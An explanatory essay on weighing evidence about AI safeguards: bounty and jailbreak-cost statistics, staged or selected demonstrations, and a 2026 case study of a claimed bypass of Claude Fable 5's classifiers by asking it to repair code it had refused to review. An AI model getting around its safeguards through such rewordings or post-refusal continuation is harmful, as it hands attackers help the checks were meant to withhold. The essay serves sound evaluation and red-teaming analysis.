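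All these comparisons assume that the attackers were equally skilled, that the graders used the same criterion, and that neither system changed during its test. They also assume a steady rate, which is doubtful because all four full passes in the demo came on the last two of seven days. If each pass had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of this would be (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Perhaps people worked harder after Anthropic announced the prizes. If half of the work was done in those two days, the chance rises to 6%. But the attackers had probably also learned something by then.

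Total hours are a poor measure of effort because people get better at finding weaknesses as they work. People who found serious weaknesses in a later test of Anthropic's classifiers had spent an average of 27 hours each. A thousand hours could mean 20 people working 50 hours each, which is longer than that average, or 200 people who each give up after five.

### If the demo had closed on day five

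If Anthropic had planned a five-day contest, it could have honestly announced that hundreds of people had attacked the system and none had passed all eight levels. Two days later, four people had passed them all, one with a universal jailbreak.

Whether a short contest produces a successful attack depends partly on luck. If universal jailbreaks occur at random at a steady average rate of one per week, a five-day contest has a 49% chance of seeing none. If full passes occur at an average of four per week, the chance of seeing none is 6%.

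A careful reader could have avoided the mistake on day five. If attackers worked equally hard every day, they had put in about 2,600 hours by then. The rule of three applies to hours as well, so the upper limit was three full passes in 2,600 hours, or one per 880 hours or so. The rate over the whole week was one per 925 hours, just below the limit. In the last two days alone it was about one per 260 hours, well above the limit, which holds only if later attackers are no better than earlier ones.

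### How much survival should change a reader's mind

The probability that a system is robust depends on both the upper limit and how common robust systems were to begin with. Bayes's rule combines the two.

A hypothetical group of 100 systems contains 20 robust systems, which always survive the test, and 80 fragile ones. If one fragile system in ten also survives, there are 20 robust survivors and 8 fragile ones, so a survivor is robust with probability 20/28, or 71%, more than triple the original 20%. If the test is so weak that eight fragile systems in ten survive, there are 64 fragile survivors, and the probability is 20/84, or 24%, which is barely above the original 20% however many people took part.

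The same calculation applies to bounties. Here, a fragile system yields one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, like the one in the 2025 demo, and a robust system never yields any. A fragile system has a 76% chance of yielding none in 1,000 hours, so a bounty of that length that finds none raises the probability of robustness from 20% to 25%. Finding none in 3,000 hours raises it to 36%, and finding none in 11,000 hours raises it to about 83%.

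People can reasonably disagree about the starting figure, but the record of similar defenses is one guide. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve of the published defenses they retested. By the exact version of the rule of three, that result is consistent with up to 22% of such defenses being robust, so 20% is near the optimistic end for a new defense of the same kind. A higher figure is reasonable for a developer whose defenses have a long record of surviving hard tests.

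Organizers can measure the other input, how often fragile systems survive, by testing an old model or a system with a planted weakness. Without such a check, readers have to guess whether one in ten fragile systems would survive the test or eight in ten.

Passing a second test adds little unless it differs from the first. Passing two independent tests, each of which one in ten fragile systems would pass, would raise the probability from 20% to 96%. But if the same people use the same methods again, a fragile system that passed the first time will probably pass the second, so the probability should stay close to the 71% reached after one test.

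### The cost of finding a jailbreak

None of these calculations accounts for the effort an attempt takes. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that success rates at a fixed number of queries do not show how much effort a jailbreak takes, since some attacks need orders of magnitude more computation than others. It proposes plotting risk against the computation an attacker uses. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort in dollars.

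FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. It first tested each combination of techniques on eight requests per domain. If a combination worked on at least half, FAR.AI tested it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that round, on all 72. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

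| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. Each is the amount FAR.AI spent on the random search for that model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. The $14,200 figure comes from a different calculation because that search found none, and dividing by zero is impossible.

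FAR.AI bases its estimate on an attacker with a limited budget who tries the combinations in random order. She tests each on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. She then tests the remaining ones on about 100 requests, enough to distinguish a method that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, and stops at the first that passes. Her expected cost is the price of a query, times the average number of queries per combination, times the number of combinations she has to try. FAR.AI raises the estimate when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks.

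For a model with no successes, FAR.AI applies the rule of three, calculating as though the pool had contained three successes, about the largest expected number compatible with finding none. The resulting limit depends on how much FAR.AI tested, so a search ten times as large that also found no success would have given a limit about ten times as high. The limit is also the same for Grok and Gemini in biology, the one domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either. The $14,200 limit therefore doesn't estimate how strong Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are or show that they are equally strong.

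The $14,200 figure is also a lower limit on the average cost. FAR.AI writes that an attacker would have to spend at least this much, but some attackers would spend less by chance. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one in fifteen would succeed for less than $1,000.

Comparing $58 with $14,200 mixes the two methods. For the imaginary attacker, the median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. The gap between Grok and the two strongest models is therefore at least 87-fold, while the headline figures suggest 245-fold. The order of the models is more reliable than the amounts. When FAR.AI varied how many requests the attacker uses for the first check, Gemini's median cost ranged from $285 to $3,300, but Grok was always cheaper than Gemini and the other two were always more expensive. The order of the domains is less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing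 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts hacking at $24 for Grok, which makes it Grok's weakest domain. For the imaginary attacker, hacking costs $206, the highest cost among the four domains in which FAR.AI found anything.

The announcement also states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain, but the technical report doesn't support this. The $58 buys a method that is universal in at least one domain, and most methods found at random worked in only one.

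FAR.AI's automatic grader probably made all the models look safer than they are. Checked against human labels, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 24% of real successes. If the misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the grader missed a third of successes, so under the same assumption even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and not count as universal. The misses can't have been perfectly even, because the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, clean results in biology are less reliable than clean results in other areas.

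FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health." Its cost figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the time it took to build. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Most importantly, it used only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones that adjust to the target's responses and tend to do better against strong defenses. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated adaptive attack found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330.

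A developer can use such a figure to judge whether its safeguards would deter the attackers in its threat model. A bored teenager won't spend $14,200, but a well-funded terrorist group might. FAR.AI adds that attackers can choose among models. An attacker satisfied with Grok's help would still pay $58 even if the developer of a strong model made it ten times harder to break.

The results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested some models' predecessors two weeks earlier and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the biological jailbreaks disappeared, but the number in every other domain stayed about the same or rose. FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, and the July prices shouldn't be applied to newer models. In November 2026, Gray Swan published its own results for two newer models. Jailbreak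 attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%. Nobody can convert these per-attempt rates into FAR.AI's dollar figures without knowing what each attempt cost and how many requests the same method would work for.

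## Recognizing selected and staged demonstrations

The calculations above assume that the organizer reports every attempt. An organizer who controls what the audience sees can mislead it without faking anything. She can choose the best run, set an easier test than the claim requires, stop when the results look good, show a different system from the one on sale, or publish only favorable results.

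### Choosing the best run

Suppose one attack in five gets a recipe out of the bakery's chatbot. The chance that the chatbot blocks ten attacks in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the owner films twenty takes of ten attacks each, the chance that at least one take is clean is 1 − (1 − 0.107)²⁰, or about 90%. She can post that take as a genuine video of her chatbot withstanding ten attacks, even though about 40 of the 200 attacks across all twenty takes would have succeeded.

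| Attacks that succeed | Chance of a clean take in one try | In five tries | In twenty tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 5 | 11% | 43% | 90% |
| 1 in 3 | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

The video is still weak evidence that the chatbot isn't hopeless, since a chatbot that let through half of all attacks would rarely block all ten in a take, even with twenty tries. Ten blocked attacks would put a 95% upper limit on the attack success rate of 26% if viewers knew that the owner had filmed only once, or 45% if they knew that she had picked the best of twenty takes. Viewers who don't know the number of takes can't calculate a limit.

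The owner can save herself work by leaving the camera running and deciding afterward where the clip starts and ends. With the same chatbot, it takes about 42 attacks on average to get ten blocked in a row. An organizer can benefit from the same effect by not announcing a closing date and then closing the contest during a quiet spell.

A live demonstration prevents the presenter from choosing among recorded takes, but she may have tested beforehand which attacks the chatbot blocks. The demonstration is more convincing if someone in the audience picks the attacks.

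### Experiments and displays

In 1984, engineers in Britain and the United States staged two crashes to test safety technology. The sociologist Harry Collins compared them in his 1988 paper *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*. In an experiment, as Collins uses the word, the investigators don't yet know what will happen, and specialists may disagree about what the result means. In a display, the performers have already done the uncertain work in private and are showing an audience something they expect to work. The audience sees a clear result but not the choices that made it clear, so it may mistake a display for an experiment.

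The British crash was a display in this sense. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran power stations in England and Wales, transported used nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers called flasks. To reassure the public, it crashed a driverless train into a flask at 100 miles per hour on July 17, 1984, while millions watched on television. Engineers had pressurized the flask to 100 pounds per square inch, and it lost only 0.29 pounds per square inch, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that anyone still unconvinced was "not going to be convinced by anything" (Collins and Pinch, *Crash!*, 2002).

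The engineers had good reason to expect this result. *SMASH HIT ! MAGNOX LESSON FOR TODAY* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) describes the crash as part of a four-year program that cost about £4 million. The engineers had already dropped models at several scales, and in March 1984 a full-size flask passed the nine-meter drop test that international rules required. They also took measurements during the train crash, so it wasn't purely a show, but the most informative tests had mostly taken place before the public crash.

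Critics objected to the conditions the board had chosen. Collins discusses Greenpeace's objections that the locomotive crumpled on impact and that a flask thrown against something rigid, such as the base of a bridge, could suffer more damage. Other critics pointed out that flasks regularly crossed bridges more than 40 meters high. The board's survey partly supported this worry. Tso and colleagues report that surveyors visited 77 of the bridges on the flasks' routes and found that 55 were higher than nine meters, the highest being 50 meters. A fall from a high bridge could still do less damage than the official test, because the test drops the flask onto a rigid target, which is more damaging than soil. Comparing the two depends on the engineers' calculations, which television viewers couldn't see. The crash showed that one type of flask could survive one very violent collision, a much narrower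 claim than Marshall's.

The American crash went wrong in front of the cameras. On December 1, 1984, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) crashed a remote-controlled Boeing 720 on a dry lakebed in California to test a fuel additive meant to prevent fires after survivable crashes. According to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), the plane was supposed to land on its belly with its wings level, and steel posts would cut open the fuel tanks but leave the cabin intact. Instead, the left wing hit the ground first and the plane slid almost sideways. A post destroyed an engine, and the leaking fuel burst into a fireball. Firefighters took more than an hour to put the fire out completely, and the FAA dropped its plan to require the additive.

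The additive looked like a plain failure to anyone watching, and NASA also concludes that it was ineffective. Specialists were more divided. The additive's supporters argued that it had prevented an even hotter fire, which is hard to check because nobody crashed a second plane in the same way with ordinary fuel. Hayduk (1986) wrote in *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration* that the crash was much more severe than planned and that most people considered it unrepresentative of the crashes in which the additive was supposed to help. The FAA still concluded in its final report, *Antimisting-fuel research and development for commercial aircraft*, that a modified fuel could give significant protection in survivable crashes.

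The fireball showed that the additive does not prevent fires in every crash, but it was poor evidence about how the additive performs in milder crashes. Readers who discount a success because the test was too easy should be equally careful with a failure that occurred outside the conditions the claim covers.

### Tesla's self-driving video

In 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving through streets and along a highway, with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, shared it with the words "no human input at all," as This Is Tucson reports.

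More than six years later, Reuters found testimony about how Tesla had made its self-driving video. Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, had testified in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), he said the video showed abilities the system didn't have, such as stopping at a red light and accelerating at a green one. Boing Boing (2023) reports that the car followed a predetermined route and that human drivers intervened. Fortune (2023) adds that the car made mistakes on test runs along that route and crashed into a fence, which neither Tesla nor Musk mentioned when promoting the video.

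Tesla therefore combined two kinds of selection. It left out the bad runs, and it showed a car that could do things its customers' cars couldn't. The second problem is more serious for a buyer, because even if the car had completed the route perfectly a hundred times in a row, customers would have learned little about how their own cars would behave on other roads.

Elluswamy testified that the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get in 2016. That purpose would have been reasonable if the caption had stated it. Instead, the caption described the car as driving itself, and viewers had no way to find out about the route, the interventions or the fence.

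### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google released a video in which its new AI model Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw in real time. Google disclosed in a footnote, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers.

More importantly, Gemini had not been responding to speech or moving pictures, as the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* explains. After the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked about the video, Google told her that it had given Gemini still images from the footage and typed prompts.

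The prompts also contained help that viewers didn't see. In one scene, Gemini appears to invent a game in which the player points to countries on a map. The BBC found that a person had first given Gemini examples of a correct and an incorrect answer, and that Gemini could then make up clues and judge the player's answers from still images. Doing that was impressive for 2023, but following an example is easier than inventing a game.

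Google defended the video. A spokesperson told the BBC that it showed real prompts and outputs. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called it "completely real" apart from some shortening (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Google had also described its method in a blog post the day it released the video, so people who looked for the facts could find them.

The defense is partly right, because Gemini did produce the answers. But viewers would conclude that it could hold a spoken conversation about live video, and the recording didn't test that. The footnote may have misled viewers further, since someone who reads about two minor edits will probably assume there were no major ones. A disclosure is useful only if it covers the changes that affect the claim and appears where people will see it.

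### Choosing among 27 scores

A developer can also select among test results without making a video. In her blog post *Some statistical dirty laundry* (2015), Mayo argues that research methods that suppress negative results make it so easy to find apparent support for a theory that the support should count as no evidence.

The clearest AI example concerns Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of models that is unrelated to Gray Swan's Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the website converts the votes into scores. The scores measure visitors' preferences, not safety, but a developer could choose among safety scores just as it could among these.

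*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Scores depend partly on luck, so the highest of several will usually be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

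The website's operator, Arena, replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping error ranges, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that picks the best of many scores takes advantage of this noise. The error ranges were roughly 20 points either way. If they are 95% ranges, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

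Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports its result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink toward zero as new votes come in. The size of the advantage is uncertain, and the simulation is the weakest part of the paper's case.

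The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that favored a few large companies, and they found no academic laboratory using it. Arena answers that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena has an interest in defending its own ranking. But neither side disputes that developers could test several versions and leave most of the scores unpublished.

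In its first reply, Arena emphasized that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed that the reply didn't address how a developer can choose that model after seeing all the private scores. He added that the hidden scores would have helped outsiders judge how well each company was doing.

New votes are a good way to correct for luck, if readers wait for them. Arena promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. A developer that tested exactly ten identical models would therefore get no label, even though the best of them would score about 17 points too high on average, given error ranges like those in the experiment.

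New votes don't help readers judge the released model if the leaderboard ranks a different one. Singh and colleagues warned that the site didn't guarantee that the two were the same. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on the leaderboard, but Meta released a different version to the public.

The same selection would distort a safety test. Suppose a developer builds 27 versions of a classifier, each of which lets through 5% of attacks, and tries 400 attacks on each. On average, the lowest rate measured will be about 3%. If the developer releases that version and advertises the 3%, customers will find that it lets through 5%. The developer can avoid this by choosing the version with one test and measuring it with a new one.

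### When staging is legitimate

Some honest demonstrations follow a script. A teacher explaining indirect prompt injection can build a flour merchant's web page, hide an instruction on it, and film an agent following the instruction and doubling its order. It doesn't matter that she wrote the page or filmed the scene six times, because she is explaining how the attack works, not how often it succeeds. She only has to tell viewers that it is a reconstruction.

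A presenter may also show only the best run to prove that something is possible, since one real jailbreak refutes the claim that nobody can do it. The audience still needs to know that the attack worked on the stated system without hidden help. If the presenter also uses the video to suggest that the attack often works, they need to report the failed attempts. Researchers who warn about AI risks can mislead people by leaving out those attempts as easily as companies can.

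A staged demonstration can also draw attention to evidence that outsiders can examine elsewhere. The British electricity board's engineers presented their flask program in 21 papers at a 1985 seminar, so specialists could check the reasoning behind the televised crash. A developer could likewise publish its full test results alongside a short video of its model refusing requests. Viewers should then judge the model by the test results.

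A chosen success is very weak evidence that something can't happen or happens very rarely. The bakery's clean take shows only that the chatbot can block ten attacks in a row.

### Questions to ask about any demonstration

A bad answer to one of the following questions means that the demonstration gives less reason to believe the claim, not that the claim is false. A presenter who won't answer should get no benefit of the doubt.

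| Question | Answer that should lower confidence |
|---|---|
| How many runs did the presenter make, and how did she choose this one? | She picked it afterward and doesn't give the total |
| Who chose the inputs? | The presenter did, after trying them out in private |
| When did the presenter decide where the test would end? | After seeing some of the results |
| Can customers use exactly this system? | No, it is a prototype or a specially tuned version |
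| What did people do off camera? | They supplied hints, planned the route or stepped in when something went wrong |
| How does the test compare with the hardest conditions the claim covers? | It was milder, like a fixed list of old attacks or a contest that bans the obvious methods |
| Would a bad system probably have failed? | No, or nobody has tried one |
| What happened in the tests that the presenter didn't publish? | She won't say whether there were any |
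| Does the caption match what the audience saw? | The audience saw one success, but the caption promises that the system always works |
| Can outsiders repeat the test? | No, or only with the presenter's permission to publish |

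## Checking a claimed break: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

A person who announces a break can mislead an audience as easily as a developer can, for example by showing only the attempt that worked or by crediting an answer to the wrong model. Claims of a break can also have large consequences. In June 2026, a report that researchers had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. Customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks, though hardly anyone outside the companies and the government had read the report.

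### The launch claims

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations because it is skilled at finding software flaws and writing *exploits*, programs that attack a computer through a flaw. Fable 5 adds classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request that a classifier flags.

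In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Even the system jailbroken in the 2025 demo would probably have lasted that long. SC Media reported more details from the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model. Bounty participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks. In a separate test, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could back up and retry whenever a classifier blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

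Anthropic also reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those runs, so the result shows that they detect ordinary hacking requests but is poor evidence that they would detect disguised ones.

Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is probably impossible and that it wanted to make them slow and difficult enough to catch in time. It also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress toward one in a short test. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic reported in the system card that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. A further jailbreak would therefore damage Anthropic's claim only if it took little effort to find and enabled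 something dangerous.

### Pliny's screenshots

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he used several AI agents together and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He also posted what he said was the model's system prompt.

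Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, a technique that works on nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers running. It added that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

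Outsiders could check only part of this. Anyone who knew enough chemistry could compare the answers with a textbook, but a screenshot doesn't show which model wrote the text. Evaluators also had trouble telling which model had answered when Anthropic rerouted their prompts to Opus 4.8. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so it was well placed to trace the answers, but its reply, as SecurityWeek reports it, doesn't specify which ones came from another model.

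The two sides also meant different things by "jailbreak". For Anthropic, the term required a bypass of the core safeguards and meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. A model's trained refusals are a safeguard too, so if one of the forbidden answers came from Fable 5, Pliny had bypassed one layer of the defense, but he had not shown that he could bypass the classifiers. The classifiers don't cover psychological manipulation, for instance, so an answer on that subject couldn't show that they had failed. The system prompt is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

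### Amazon's report and the export controls

The claim that led the government to act came from Amazon. The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information for cyberattacks.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. CNAS reports that Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence", while the administration attributed it to a "highly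 credible trusted partner".

The fullest public account of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic had sent her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to repair the code, Fable 5 complied, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

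Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use a request for repairs to locate flaws. The bakery's chatbot could fail in a similar way. It might refuse to give out the secret bun recipe, but reveal it when a cousin asks it to correct a bun recipe full of mistakes.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but the two accounts may describe the same code, because a script that tests a fix often has to trigger the original flaw.

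### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic then gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models as a control. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model on its list. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart.

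This is good evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It doesn't settle whether the safeguards worked, because what other models can do doesn't change the fact that Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it.

The control test was also too easy to show which model was best at finding flaws. The flaws in Amazon's test were already public or planted, and weaker models found them too. A more informative test would use flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, and check whether Fable 5 reveals them when asked for repairs. Anthropic's account doesn't include such a test.

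Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, includes indirectly relevant figures that compare three models with their safeguards off.

| Result | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on open-source software in which the model found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Targets in that test on which it developed the most serious kind of attack | 17 | 13 | 4 |
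| Working exploits for the Firefox browser in 250 tries | 245 | 221 | 131 |

The models were about equally good at finding flaws in this test but differed greatly at exploiting them. If the same held in June, a bypass that only helps people find flaws would have exposed much less of what Mythos can do than one that gets it to write exploits. But Opus 5 is newer than the models in Anthropic's control test. Automated tools could also already crash the software, so the test may have contained few flaws that only the best model could find.

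### The patch and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the report more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity.

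The 99% figure is for one known technique, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who changes the request. Even with the original technique, an attacker with a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt would have about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

Under the fix, a request that Fable 5 blocks goes to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws in Anthropic's control test. Unless the safeguards on Opus 4.8 stop the request, the user may get much the same answer. That would be a problem only if the flaws in the report were dangerous to reveal.

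Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction was too strong, at least for the exact technique, but Anthropic confirmed the second when it acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In July, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

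### Was it a failure of the safeguards?

Moussouris doesn't consider the finding a bypass. In her view, Fable 5 was repairing code, explaining the repair and writing a test for it, which defenders need a model to do. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models, some of them Chinese, could review code in a similar way. But Moussouris acknowledged that the colleagues who signed hadn't read the report, so their signatures are evidence that the profession values these tools rather than evidence about what Amazon found.

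The opposing view is that any bypass discredits a claim of strong safeguards. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser. Sacks argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, the public has Mythos. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as unusually capable at hacking.

Sacks is right that a great deal depended on the classifiers. The simplicity of the technique also counts against them. Like the bakery owner's ban on the word "recipe", the classifier apparently reacted more to a request's wording than to what the model would have to do. If rewording one request was enough to get past it, other rewordings might produce something worse.

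But his argument treats the safeguards as a single barrier. Anthropic's classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, a band Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak can get past a classifier and into this margin without reaching the exploits and malware that the margin is meant to keep out of reach. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only the margin, and the known facts fit this. They don't rule out Sacks's fear, though, because testers used the technique on easy targets.

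Both sides could therefore be partly right. Amazon's researchers had found a way around a refusal, and nobody had shown that it gave attackers the full abilities of Mythos.

### Evidence and interests

Most of the evidence was in the hands of people with something to gain or lose.

| Evidence | Who could check it | Interests involved |
|---|---|---|
| The clean bounty | Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's totals, though they could attack the released model themselves | Anthropic was selling the model |
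| Pliny's screenshots | Anyone could judge the content, but tracing the model required Anthropic's records | Pliny is known for jailbreaks, and Anthropic had a launch to defend |
| Amazon's report | Amazon, Anthropic, the government and Moussouris | Amazon's cloud service sells access to Fable 5 |
| The control test | Outsiders could query the weaker models but didn't have Amazon's full test | Anthropic wanted the controls lifted |
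| Moussouris's account | Readers of the report | Anthropic chose her, and she has long campaigned against broad export controls on security work |
| Praise for the safeguards from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center | The public had only Anthropic's summary | CAISI belongs to the department that issued the controls |

Moussouris said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). Her account matches Anthropic's on the main facts, but she got the report from Anthropic, so the agreement isn't fully independent.

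Politics made the government's judgment harder to interpret. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive, pointing to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. An unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have made matters worse. None of this helps determine whether the technique was dangerous. If Amazon had let two or three laboratories repeat its test confidentially, the argument about motives would have mattered much less.

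### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The companies and the government had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
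- *Breadth* is how many different attack tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets zero.

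The sum determines which of five levels the jailbreak gets, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its breadth or ease.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, for example because the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. This prevents a developer from arguing down an embarrassing score.

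Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's control test is right, Amazon's finding would also be rated CJS-0, the scale's lowest category, even though it led the US government to stop foreigners from using the model. The government's haste may explain some of the mismatch between the rating and the response, but some comes from the scale itself, because its ratings depend almost entirely on the first axis.

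A developer grading its own failures also has the most freedom on that axis. It chooses the weaker models, the tasks and the number of tries, and easy tasks tend to produce a gain of zero. The floor doesn't prevent this, because it only stops people from lowering a score after it has been calculated. An outside grader should choose the tasks, or at least the developer should publish them.

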